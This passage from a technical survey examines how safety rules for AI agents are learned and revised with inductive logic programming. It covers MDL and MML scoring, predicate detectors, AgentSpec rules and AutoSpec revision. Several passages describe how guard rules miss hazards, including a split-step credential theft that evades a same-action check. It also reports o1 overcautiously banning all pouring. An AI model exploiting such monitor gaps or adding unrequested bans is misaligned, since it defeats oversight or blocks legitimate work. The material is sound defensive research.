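| 2 predicates, up to two conditions | 9 | 104 |
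| 23 predicates, up to three conditions | 15,227 | 253 |
| 24 predicates, up to three conditions | 17,345 | 256 |
| 24 predicates, one or two clauses of up to three conditions | about 150 million | 437 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, so adding the 24th predicate requires only three more. It is therefore not worth leaving out a predicate that might be the one that matters just to reduce the number of labels. Allowing rules to name actions requires many more examples. If the learner may list any of N possible actions, the language contains 2^N rules and the formula gives about 14N examples, many times the number of possible actions.

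Cropper and Dumančić cite a related 1987 result by Blumer and colleagues that if two languages both contain the target rule, the smaller one leads to fewer errors. A designer who doesn't know the target rule cannot check whether both languages contain it.

The bound assumes that training cases and future cases come independently from the same source, that the labels are correct and that some rule in the language fits every case. The designer must also fix the language before looking at the examples. If they choose the predicates afterwards, |H| has to count the rules from every vocabulary they might have chosen.

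None of these conditions involves the owner's reasons. In the office that backs up only its temporary folder, rule A has an error of zero. The guarantee no longer holds when the backup schedule changes, because future cases then come from a different source. Phua makes a similar distinction for a pretrained rule learner. Within each dataset, the held-out cases come from the same source as the examples. For transfer between datasets, Phua assumes that short combinations of "and" and "or" describe many tasks, and offers no formal guarantee.

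The bound also counts blocking a safe action and allowing a hazardous one as equal errors. If one action in a hundred is hazardous, a rule that blocks nothing has an error of 1%, below the 5% limit. To guarantee that the rule blocks at least nine in ten hazardous actions, the designer would have to set ε to 0.001, which raises the requirement to nearly 12,800 examples.

### Deciding whether a predicate holds

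Each predicate needs a detector, a procedure that decides whether the predicate is true of a given case. For software agents, this is often a short function that looks for patterns in code. Such functions can miss relevant behaviour. In one worked example from Ma and colleagues, a script reaches the network by launching another program, so the predicate for network calls stays false. In another, a rule about destructive commands misses a deletion made with the Python function `shutil.rmtree`. Both fixes use other predicates.

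A rule can generalise only as well as its detectors. Suppose the *deletes* detector recognises 95% of deletions, and the *has_backup* detector correctly reports no backup for 95% of files without one. If the errors are independent, rule B will block only about 90% of the deletions it should, even though its wording is correct.

Robots that work from camera images need neural detectors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the safety rules from experts and train a network to judge the predicates. An existing model finds the objects in an image, and the network gives each atom, such as "the scissors are close to the person", a value between 0 and 1. The program computes "not" as 1 − x, multiplies the values of conditions joined by "and", and takes a smoothed maximum over alternatives. Every step is differentiable, so training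 can use an error in the verdict on a whole scene to correct how the network judges individual predicates. This means people don't have to label every predicate in every image.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on images of a real robot in seven tasks. A single model trained on all seven classified 92% of scenes correctly, compared with 44% to 55% for two small vision-language models. The learned predicates also remained accurate on objects and tasks that were not in their training data. This is evidence that the predicates transfer within one benchmark, but it doesn't show that learned rules transfer, because experts supplied the rules. The main comparison of individual predicates used only five test images per predicate. The system also depends on the model that finds the objects. If that model fails to detect a person, the system cannot apply the rule about scissors.

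Training predicates through the final verdict can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the verdicts are right but the predicates have the wrong meanings. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights. Both are reasons to stop, so the confusion can cause harm only in situations where the two call for different actions.

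*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Suppose a network reads pairs of digits between 0 and 3, and its only feedback is that each pair must sum to 3. If it misreads every digit d as 3 − d, each pair still sums to 3, so the feedback never corrects the error. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), many tasks do not provide enough information for a model to learn the right concepts.

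Rule B has the same weakness if its detectors learn only from safe and unsafe labels. The network could learn to treat *deletes* as "deletes a file that has no backup" and make *has_backup* always false. The owner would read the rule she intended and see correct verdicts, but *has_backup* would be useless in any other rule, such as one about overwriting files. She could discover this by checking some of the predicates directly, but not by running more tests of the verdicts.

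### Inventing new predicates

Some ILP systems can add new predicates to their vocabulary, which is known as predicate invention. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a learner that must define *grandparent* using only *mother* and *father*. The learner can invent a predicate that holds for either kind of parent and use it twice, instead of writing a clause for each of the four combinations. The system gives the new predicate a label such as *inv*, so people may struggle to understand what it means or where else to use it.

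Predicate invention defines new predicates from existing ones, so it adds no information. If two actions agree on every supplied predicate, they also agree on anything defined from those predicates. No program could therefore invent *has_backup* from *deletes* and *in_temp* alone, but one could if the background knowledge also recorded which files are copies of which others. A designer who can't guess the right concept may do better to supply more raw facts.

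Numerical thresholds add a further difficulty. In one benchmark in *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), the correct rules combine chains of links with a score above some threshold. Without predicate invention, the learner failed on all but the simplest task. With invention alone, it found the chains but was still inaccurate, because it also needed a numerical solver to fit the threshold. To learn a rule that requires a backup less than a day old, a learner would likewise have to connect the file to its copy and choose the time limit.

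### Vocabularies from language models

Language models can suggest predicates that have meaningful names. In *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a few examples and proposes definitions. The logic programming language Prolog then runs each definition on a sample of examples and returns the results so that the model can revise it. Aleph learns the final rule using both the original predicates and the new ones.

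Yu and colleagues tested this on nine types of poker hand, which they disguised as trains so that the model could not rely on knowledge of poker. They counted a trial as successful only if it produced the correct rule, which is a stricter test than accuracy. When the cards had no fixed positions, Aleph on its own learned none of the nine. Averaged over seven language models, the success rate was 58% with invented predicates and 80% once Prolog checked them. Aleph failed on its own partly because of its starting vocabulary. A rule for a pair must require two different cards of the same rank, but Aleph had no way to express "different", which a designer could have added by hand.

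The program first runs a quick search for rules, and invents new predicates only if every rule it finds covers a single example. This test detects a vocabulary with which the learner can only memorise examples. But it would miss the problem in the office, because rule A covers four unsafe actions without any predicate for backups.

Predicates from earlier hands raised the success rate on straight flushes from 63% to 94%, but lowered it on plain flushes from 100% to 91%. Knowledge therefore transferred between related concepts, with some interference. Yu and colleagues did not test any other domain.

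Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, leave more of the design to language models. One model proposes the predicates, types, modes and length limits after reading sample descriptions, and another criticises the proposal. A model then translates all the descriptions into facts, and an ILP system called MAXSYNTH learns the rules from them. In the main test, with 10% of the training labels wrong, the method was about 88% accurate at judging whether shoes suit business occasions, and 77% to 81% accurate at Zendo, a game of finding a hidden rule about arrangements of pieces. Another method, in which a language model writes and refines the rules itself, reached 95% to 98% on shoes with the three models that could run it, but 47% to 60% on Zendo.

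These tests do not show transfer to new conditions, because Yang and colleagues drew the training and test cases from the same generator. The generator also wrote each description from a template that stated every relevant attribute, whereas a real incident report may not mention whether a backup existed. Their example of a learned rule accepts any shoe that is formal and expensive, but the generator's corresponding rule also requires black leather.

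A language model may also use predicates outside the vocabulary it is given. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's rule generator with a language model and keeps Prolog to test the candidate rules. Three language models each solved all 30 benchmark tasks in the study, as Popper did. They still solved them all when the researchers replaced the predicate names with meaningless labels, though they needed more attempts. In one Zendo task, the model used an inequality test that the designer had not declared. This helped, but the declarations no longer define the hypothesis language. A designer who left out action names to prevent memorising would have to check every rule for them, and could not calculate |H| from the declarations.

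In this experiment, a task counted as solved if the rules fitted the given examples, so the perfect scores don't measure generalisation. One task was to learn rules for working out which memory locations a program's pointers may refer to, and it had no negative examples. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts to fit the examples and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. One language model produced the textbook rules at once. Another found a correct rule but introduced a mistake while trying to shorten it, and the examples did not reveal the mistake. Textbook knowledge helps when the intended rule is a standard one, but it could just as easily lead a model to rule A, which is also a familiar kind of rule.

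*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes predicate invention by language models as a research programme rather than a finished result. It adds that formal verification can show that a predicate is consistent with stated premises, but not that it matches a regularity in nature. Similarly, Prolog could confirm that a proposed *has_backup* predicate separates the owner's examples, but not that anyone could restore the files.

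### Removing rules before the search

A wide vocabulary also slows the search for rules. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, count at least 3,183,545 possible rules in a toy language with eight predicates, four variables and at most four literals per rule. Their program, Shrinker, removes rules that are pointless whatever the examples are. For instance, it discards a rule that requires a number to be both odd and even, and one that requires a number to be both odd and an integer, because every odd number is an integer.

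Ten seconds of preprocessing with Shrinker reduced Popper's learning time on 178 of 419 tasks, by 20 minutes on average. Accuracy on held-out examples rose on 15 tasks and fell on 24, mainly because of a restriction in how Popper writes rules. The tasks included drug design, games and visual puzzles, but Cropper and colleagues tested each learned rule only on its own task, so the results show faster learning but not whether rules transfer to other tasks.

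Shrinker cannot choose between rules A and B. The proof that it keeps the best rules does not cover negation, and it assumes that the background facts are correct and complete. The folder and backup columns are identical in the eight office actions, so if Shrinker had only those facts, it would treat either condition as redundant when the other is present. It would then discard the most cautious candidate, which permits a deletion only if the file is in the temporary folder and has a backup. The designer could prevent this by including facts about other files on the computer, as long as those files include a temporary file with no backup and a backed-up file outside the temporary folder.

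## Choosing between rules that fit: shortness and compression

Even a well-chosen language usually contains several rules that fit the examples, and the learner has to choose one. Most ILP systems score each candidate and return the one with the best score. The score nearly always penalises mistakes on the examples. It often penalises length too, on the view that a short rule probably describes a pattern in the data, while a long one may only list the examples.

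### Counting literals and mistakes

Minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, treats learning as compression. Suppose the owner of the office computer wants to tell a colleague which actions are unsafe, and the colleague already has the facts about each action. She can send a rule plus a list of the cases it gets wrong. The best rule h for the examples E is the one that makes this message shortest, so the learner minimises

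L(h) + L(E | h),

where L(h) is the length of the rule and L(E | h) is the length of the corrections. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, built a simple version of this into MAXSYNTH, an extension of Popper:

cost(h) = size(h) + missed hazards + false alarms.

The size is the number of literals, including the one before the "if". For the eight office actions, the costs are:

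| Rule | Literals | Missed hazards | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: block deletions outside the temporary folder | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B: block deletions without a backup | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Block only what both A and B block | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Block every deletion | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No rule | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Block every action | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Block whatever either A or B blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
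| C: list the four unsafe actions | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

MAXSYNTH has no negation, so its designer would have to supply "outside the temporary folder" and "has no backup" as predicates, but the counts stay the same. The list scores 8 if each entry needs a condition to name its action, as in `unsafe(X) :- is_d1(X)`. As four bare facts it would score 4, which is no better than having no rule. Each entry removes one mistake but adds at least one literal, so memorising never improves the score. Rules A and B do improve it, because their three literals cover four hazards and would cover four hundred without getting longer.

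But A and B get the same score. The most cautious rule that fits, which blocks everything that A or B blocks, is twice as long as either because it needs two clauses.

Counting one literal as equal to one mistake is only a convention. Picking a literal from 24 predicates, each with or without "not", takes log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits. Identifying one exception among 1,000 examples takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. By this measure, a mistake should count nearly twice as much as a literal.

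### When a hazard is rare

The same arithmetic can make the learner reject a correct rule. Suppose the owner had labelled only d1 and d2 as unsafe, and the same four actions as safe. Having no rule now scores 2 and rule B still scores 3. The learner picks the lowest score, so it returns no rule and the agent may delete anything. The labels are right and the vocabulary is adequate, but there are too few examples to justify the rule.

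A rule with s literals and f false alarms beats having no rule only if it catches more than s + f labelled hazards. A three-literal rule therefore needs at least four examples. A rule against contacting an outside server after reading a password file might take five literals, so it would need six recorded thefts. MAXSYNTH uses this fact to speed up its search, by skipping versions of a rule that have more literals than the number of positive examples they could cover. The minimum number of examples does not rise as reports of other hazards accumulate, unlike the pruning threshold in World2Rules, but a hazard with two recorded incidents still falls below it.

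A designer can change the result by counting each missed hazard w times:

cost(h) = size(h) + w × missed hazards + false alarms.

With w = 2 and two unsafe examples, the total penalty is 4 with no rule and 3 with rule B, so the learner keeps rule B. This weighting also leads to more false alarms, because the learner will now accept one extra false alarm to catch one more labelled hazard with a rule of the same length, and with w = 10 it will accept nine.

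A high weight w also gives wrong labels more influence. Suppose the log contains d1 to d6 and ten reads of files like the price list, and the owner has marked one of the reads unsafe by mistake. Rule B misses that read, so it scores 3 + w, where lower is better. A rule that blocks every action on a file with no backup has two literals and catches the mislabelled read. It also raises false alarms on the other nine reads, so it scores 11. Rule B has the lower score while w is below 8. At a weight of 10, the broader rule would be chosen, and a single labelling mistake would stop the agent from reading any file that lacks a backup.

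Raising the weight w on missed hazards also makes memorising worthwhile. If naming an action adds two literals and removes a penalty of w, then whenever w is above 2, a learner that can name actions will list each hazard its other clauses miss. A designer who raises the weight should therefore keep action names out of the rule language.

ILASP lets the designer give each example its own penalty. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) defines the score as the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they get wrong. An infinite penalty forces the learner to get an example right. The owner could give an infinite penalty to an incident that someone has investigated and a penalty of 1 to an example she labelled in passing. If two examples with infinite penalties have the same value for every predicate but different labels, ILASP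 finds no solution, which would alert her to a wrong label or a missing predicate.

Law and colleagues needed penalties to learn, from annotated videos, rules for when two people start or stop meeting. Only 22 of the 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments contained a change in who was meeting. They gave those 22 a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1 ILASP would probably have learned no rules. On held-out data, ILASP reached 83% precision and 85% recall, compared with 68% and 95% for an earlier system called OLED. ILASP has the better F1 score, at 84% to 79%. But if these events had been hazards, ILASP would have missed about 15% of them and OLED about 5%, so many safety engineers would choose OLED.

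### Learning from wrong labels

Researchers brought MDL into Popper mainly to cope with wrong labels. The original Popper accepted only rules that fitted every example, so one wrong label could prevent it from returning any. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) introduced Noisy Popper, which discards candidate rules less strictly and weighs each one's accuracy against its length. It was tested on puzzles about which trains are eastbound, using 50 positive and 50 negative examples. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, Noisy Popper classified every test train correctly, while Popper classified 50% correctly.

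That 50% was the default score for a system that returned no rule. The gap narrowed once Wahlig changed Popper to return the best rule it had seen. On nine tasks about lists of numbers, with 20% of labels wrong, the two systems differed by more than four points on only one, where Noisy Popper scored 100% and Popper 86%. Noisy Popper was up to about 20 times slower on the trains.

MAXSYNTH made the approach faster and more accurate. Hocquette and colleagues compared it with Popper on 42 tasks, including drug design, games and list processing. MAXSYNTH was significantly more accurate on 25, similar on 13 and significantly less accurate on four. When they flipped 30% of the labels in a task about the rules of rock, paper, scissors, MAXSYNTH still exceeded 90% accuracy, while Popper and Aleph fell below 55%. ILASP also tolerates random errors well. Law and colleagues report that it recognised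 a certain kind of graph with well over 90% accuracy when 20% of the training labels were wrong, although it needed more examples as noise increased.

In these experiments the wrong labels were random, and random errors are hard to compress. The owner's errors, however, may follow a pattern. If she consults a backup list that omits one folder, she will mislabel every deletion in that folder the same way, and a short clause naming the folder will fit all of those labels. An MDL learner would add that clause once listing the wrong labels as exceptions took more bits than the clause itself.

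MDL can also treat correct labels as noise. In one game with no wrong labels, MAXSYNTH returned a rule set of five literals that missed two positive training examples, for a total description length of 7. Popper returned a rule set of 11 literals that missed none. MAXSYNTH was 75% accurate on test cases and Popper was 100% accurate. The two missed examples were part of the real pattern, but covering them took six more literals. If each missed example counted as w literals, the description length would be 5 + 2w for the shorter rule set and 11 for the longer one, so any weight above 3 would have reversed the choice.

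### Comparing seven cost functions

Most comparisons of cost functions mix the effect of the score with the effect of the search, because a learner that searches greedily may never reach the cheapest rule. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, removed this problem by extending Popper to find a rule set with provably the lowest cost. They ran it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains with seven cost functions. One was MDL. The other six came from three orders of priority, each with and without length as a final tie-breaker:

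- fewest mistakes of any kind;
- fewest missed positives, then fewest false alarms;
- fewest false alarms, then fewest missed positives.

The table below shows the results of applying these scores to the office computer, with length as the tie-breaker and no action names in the language. It also includes MDL with missed hazards counted twice, which Hocquette and Cropper did not test.

| Cost function | The eight actions | Only two unsafe actions | Ten reads, one marked unsafe by mistake |
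|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | A and B tie | no rule | A and B tie |
| MDL, missed hazards doubled | A and B tie | A and B tie | A and B tie |
| Fewest mistakes | A and B tie | A and B tie | A and B tie |
| Missed hazards first | A and B tie | A and B tie | blocks every read |
| False alarms first | A and B tie | A and B tie | A and B tie |

Minimising mistakes first and length second does well in all three columns. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) also uses this method. Its weakness is that, when rules may name actions, the learner would add a clause for the mislabelled read, because no saving in length can outweigh a mistake. MDL would not add that clause.

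Minimising mistakes and then length also performed best overall in the experiments. It ranked first in 15 of the 25 domains, including ties, against 10 for MDL. Average accuracy was 88% for minimising mistakes alone, 87% with length as a tie-breaker and 83% for MDL. MDL also had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases) of the seven criteria. Balanced accuracy is more relevant for a safety rule, because a rule that allows everything can have high accuracy when hazards are rare.

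MDL's relative accuracy depended heavily on the number of positive examples. It was the most accurate with more than 100 but did significantly worse than the others with fewer than 10, and it learned nothing on a task about satellite faults with nine. In another domain, the rule that made the fewest mistakes had five literals and covered five positive examples and two negative ones. MDL rejected it because the literals and the negative examples added seven to the total that MDL minimises, while covering the positive examples removed only five.

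With fewer than 100 positive examples, scores that minimised missed positives first were the most accurate. That seems to suit safety rules, which often have to be learned from a short list of incidents. But the same scores were the least accurate on noisy data, because they favour rules that cover every example labelled positive, including the mislabelled ones. An incident log may well be short and unreliable. When positive examples are few, Hocquette and Cropper suggest trying both a score that minimises all mistakes and one that minimises missed positives first. They leave weighted sums of the two kinds of mistake to future work, so there is little direct evidence on how well giving missed hazards double weight works in practice.

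Rule length mattered less than how a score handled mistakes. When the score minimised all mistakes, using length as a tie-breaker raised accuracy by 1 point on Zendo and lowered it by 4 on a drug-design domain. Across domains, the effect was statistically significant on synthetic data but not on real-world data. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that people tend to build synthetic benchmarks around simple relationships, so a preference for short rules matches how the data was generated. Where a benchmark had no fixed test set, they split its examples at random, so the results mostly concern new cases of the same kind.

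### Minimum message length

Counting literals treats every predicate alike and ignores how many cases a rule covers. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, use a related principle that takes both into account. Minimum message length (MML) starts from explicit probabilities and measures cost in bits:

cost = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h).

Here P(h) is the probability of the rule before anyone sees the examples, and P(E | h) is the probability of the examples if the rule is right. The rule with the shortest total description is also the most probable given the examples, as long as the probabilities are sensible.

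Sharma and colleagues work through a small case with the numbers 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the candidate rule covers all primes. *Prime* accounts for four of the 16 background facts, or 1/4, so naming it takes 2 bits. Encoding how reliable the rule's predictions are takes another 6.5 bits, and encoding how many examples it covers takes 3.6, which brings the rule to 12.1 bits. Picking the three examples out of the four primes takes 2 bits, and encoding their labels, including the rule's error on 3, takes 3.4. The total is 17.5 bits.

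Counting the bits needed to pick out the examples matters when all the labels are the same. If the owner labels only the four unsafe deletions, MDL chooses "block every action", which has one literal and makes no mistakes. Under MML, if the agent has 1,000 possible actions, picking out the four examples takes about 35 bits with this rule, because it covers all 1,000. With a narrower rule that covers only 50 actions, it takes about 18 bits, so MML prefers the narrower rule if its extra conditions take fewer than about 17 bits to state.

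The method favours general rules by using fewer bits to name a predicate that holds more often. Together with the bits needed to pick out examples, this can distinguish between A and B. Suppose the computer holds 1,000 files, any of which the agent could read or delete, and 900 of them are outside the temporary folder while 300 have no backup. Given the eight labelled actions, and with both conditions available as predicates, the encoding that uses rule B is about 2.3 bits shorter than the one that uses rule A. If the two numbers were swapped, the encoding with rule A would be shorter by the same amount. MML can therefore be used to choose between the rules when MDL can't, but the choice depends on a count of files that is unrelated to why the owner objected to the deletions.

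To compare the two scores, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random rule sets for each task and tested the one that each score ranked best. They found no significant difference on 30 standard tasks, or after adding 10% to 50% noise. MML did better with little or unbalanced data. With 20 or 50 examples in varying proportions of positive to negative, it had higher balanced accuracy in all 12 conditions, and the difference was significant in 11. It also did better at every training size from one example to 500, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, at one example. The preference for general predicates helped only at that smallest size.

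MML's largest gains over MDL came when the examples were all positive or all negative. Using a more practical search and an approximate version of the score, it beat MDL by an average of 9 points with only positive examples and 26 with only negative ones. Given only safe examples, an MDL learner returns no rule, because having no rule makes no mistakes. MML also counts the information needed to pick out the safe examples from everything the rule allows, so it favours rules that allow little else.

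That inference assumes that every case a rule allows is equally likely to appear among the examples. This isn't true of an office log, where an allowed action may be missing because it would be pointless. MML would treat every absence from the log as evidence of a prohibition, whereas methods that learn from demonstrations use an assumed goal to tell forbidden actions from pointless ones.

### Are shorter rules more likely to be right?

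The usual argument for short rules is that there are few of them, so one is unlikely to fit by luck. The language with 24 predicates in the previous section has 1,153 single-clause rules with up to two conditions, and about 150 million rule sets with one or two clauses of up to three conditions. Suppose a rule unrelated to the owner's reasons has an even chance of matching each label. It would match all 20 labels about one time in a million, so we would expect about 0.001 lucky fits among the 1,153 short rules and about 140 among the 150 million rule sets. A short rule that fits all 20 labels therefore probably has some real connection with them. With only eight labels, we would expect four or five lucky fits even among the short rules.

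The bound on the number of examples rests on this reasoning, which is sound: a rule is unlikely to match the labels by coincidence. But the argument does not rule out that two properties occur together in the training cases but not in later cases. A proxy such as rule A fits because people tend to keep disposable files in the temporary folder, or because this office happens to back that folder up.

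The argument depends on how many rules the learner could have chosen from, not on their length. If a designer drew 1,153 long rules at random before seeing any labels, finding one that fit would be just as impressive as finding one among 1,153 short rules. Hocquette and Cropper cite a 2011 study by Zahálka and Železný that similarly concluded that overfitting depends on the number of hypotheses a learner tests rather than on their complexity.

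Pedro Domingos made an influential criticism of the argument in a 1999 paper on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. As Hocquette and Cropper summarise it, the paper distinguishes two versions of the principle. The first, which few people dispute, recommends the simpler of two rules that will do equally well on new cases, because simplicity is useful in itself. The second recommends the simpler of two rules that do equally well on the training cases, because it will probably do better on new ones. Hocquette and Cropper call this second version generally incorrect. The evidence from decision trees, which classify cases by a series of questions, is mixed. One study found that trees slightly larger than the smallest that fit the training cases often predicted better, but a later study found support for preferring small trees.

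A deeper problem is that the length of a description depends on which words the language treats as basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and find it green, or if they do not examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions for emeralds dug up after the date. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would have to mention the date to define "green".

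ILP designers routinely make this kind of choice. The default settings in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) count an ordinary condition as 1 and a negated one as 2, and favour lower totals. Under those settings, the conditions of rules A and B total 3 each. If the designer supplies *lacks_backup* as a predicate, rule B's total falls to 2 and it is chosen. If the designer supplies *outside_temp* instead, rule A is chosen, even though the files and labels are the same. Predicate invention has a similar effect, since later rules become shorter once a program has named a combination of conditions.

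The choice of description language matters less as data accumulates. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov showed independently in the 1960s that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which enough data will outweigh. But safety rules often come from a few dozen cases or fewer, and in the office example a difference of one unit in length decides which rule is chosen. More data also does not help while the two rules agree on all of it.

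Goodman's own answer was to trust predicates that people have already used in successful predictions. This would rule out predicates that contain an arbitrary date. It would be little help to the owner of the office computer, because experts already write rules about temporary folders, and *in_temp* may well have a longer record than *has_backup*.

A more modest defence is that a rule's length reflects the designer's guess about how plausible it is. Cullen Schaffer argued in 1993 that methods for avoiding overfitting are biases that help when they suit the problem, and Hocquette and Cropper's results on synthetic and real data fit that view. The guess may be good for many safety rules. People who object to an action can often say why in a sentence, so the intended rule should be short if the language has predicates for the things they mention. If the designer left those predicates out, the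 rule will be long or impossible to express.

The length of a safety rule is useful evidence of whether the learner memorised its examples. A rule that covers 40 hazards with three literals captures something the hazards share, provided that the designer fixed the language before looking at the labels. Short rules are also easier for people to check. But shortness is a poor reason to choose between rules that fit the examples but treat some new action differently, and a worse reason to drop a rule for a hazard with only two recorded cases.

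A learner can avoid that choice by returning every rule that ties for the best score. The owner would see both A and B and could choose between them by labelling two more deletions. Until she does, the agent could refuse any deletion that either rule blocks. Under MDL this combined rule has a total description length of 6, more than anything else in the first table except the list, but it misses no hazard if either A or B is the rule she intended.

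## Revising rules after mistakes and testing them on held-out cases

A rule that fits its first examples usually makes mistakes once it is in use. AutoSpec (Ma et al., June 2026) uses these mistakes to revise an AI agent's rules, widening a rule that misses a hazard and narrowing one that raises a false alarm. People label each whole run, meaning everything the agent does on one task, as safe or unsafe, and AutoSpec edits the rules until they match most of the labels.

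AutoSpec is based on counterexample-guided synthesis, a standard way of writing programs automatically. One component proposes a program, and a verifier looks for an input on which it fails. The first component's next proposal must handle that input. The verifier normally has a logical specification of correct behaviour, so it can look for failures that nobody has thought of. AutoSpec has no such specification. Its verifier replays the labelled runs, so it can find mistakes only in cases that someone has already labelled. On the office computer, rule A makes no mistakes on the eight actions, so AutoSpec would stop at once and keep it.

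Overfitting happens even with a specification. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found in *Overfitting in Synthesis* that leading synthesis tools did much worse when allowed to write a wider range of programs. The researchers attribute this partly to the longer search and partly to overfitting, and prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Their remedy is to run several learners in parallel, each with a different range of permitted programs. When there is a specification, a proposal that fits only the known counterexamples leads to another round of search, whereas AutoSpec may return such a proposal as its final answer.

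### The expert rules AutoSpec starts from

AutoSpec begins with rules that people wrote in AgentSpec, a small language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for controlling agents. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. Rule B would look like this:

```
rule @unbacked_deletion
trigger before_action
check deletes
      !has_backup
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, tell the language model to reconsider, or carry out a fixed action.

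Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, giving it 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the programs did not contain the fault the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 harmless, including every flagged program in four categories. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 59% to 54%.

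They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so these results are weak evidence about hazards that the descriptions leave out. They also had o1, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, write rules after seeing 10% of the scenarios. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some rules missed risky code because they protected only the system files named in the examples and not similar files in the same directory, which is a mild form of rule C. In the robot tests, o1 made the opposite mistake when asked to prevent unsafe pouring. It banned all pouring, even for watering a plant.

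Wang and colleagues measure how general their hand-written rules are by the number of risky cases per rule, which is 30 for code and about 21 for the robot. This measures compression more than generalisation, because it counts cases in the same benchmark the rules were written for.

### One round of revision

Each round of AutoSpec has four steps:

1. Run the current rules on all the labelled runs and collect the missed hazards and the false alarms.
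2. Give these mistakes to ILASP, the ILP system described earlier, and ask for the smallest combination of predicates that holds on every missed hazard and on no false alarm.
3. Turn the predicates that ILASP picks out into possible edits.
4. Score each edited rule set on all the labelled runs and keep the best one.

There are four basic edits:

| Edit | Effect on the rule | Mistake it repairs |
|---|---|---|
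| Add a condition | narrower | false alarm |
| Add an exception | narrower | false alarm |
| Add a branch (another clause) | wider | missed hazard |
| Relax (drop a condition) | wider | missed hazard |

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that blocks every run containing a network call. They have 10 unsafe runs and 15 safe ones. In the first round, nine false alarms come from package managers, which download software as part of normal work, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. This raises precision to 0.75. In the second round, it adds a branch for a script that stole a credential without triggering the network-call predicate. The result, in the notation used earlier, is:

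```
unsafe(X) :- net_call(X), not pkg_manager(X).
unsafe(X) :- reads_credential(X), external_host(X).
```

If the first clause catches the other nine unsafe runs, a precision of 0.75 means it also blocks three safe ones. Neither edit fixes these false alarms, so the finished rules would still block three of the 15 safe runs.

The second clause is sensible, but the example does not quite explain where it comes from. Ma and colleagues show ILASP three runs:

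| Run | Network call | Reads credential | Outside host | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed theft | no | yes | yes | no |
| False alarm | yes | no | no | yes |
| False alarm | yes | no | no | yes |

Either "reads credential" or "outside host" would be enough to separate the theft from the false alarms. A learner that minimises the number of predicates should therefore return only one of them. If it returned "reads credential", the rule would block every script that reads a password to log in. Ma and colleagues also say that the predicates in a combination must hold on the same action, but in this example they hold at different steps. If they must hold on the same action, an agent could read a password file with one command and send it out with the next without triggering the rule.

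ILASP receives only the mistakes, which keeps its task small but means that its suggestions may spoil decisions that the rules already get right. The scoring step is there to catch this. It ranks rule sets by F1, then by precision, then by how few mistakes remain, and finally by how few rules there are. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hazards caught / (2 × hazards caught + missed hazards + false alarms).

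F1 treats missed hazards and false alarms alike, and AutoSpec breaks ties in favour of precision. With 20 unsafe runs, a rule set that misses four and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 32/36, or 0.889. One that misses none and raises five false alarms has an F1 of 40/45, also 0.889. AutoSpec would keep the first because its precision is higher, even though it misses four hazards.

The office computer example shows how revision can work well. Suppose the agent starts with rule A, and the owner labels it unsafe to delete a file that is in the temporary folder and has no backup. There are now five actions labelled unsafe and four labelled safe.

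| Candidate | Missed hazards | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rule A | 1 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Relax: drop the folder condition | 0 | 2 | 0.833 |
| Add a branch for deletions without a backup | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Relax, then add an exception for files with a backup | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

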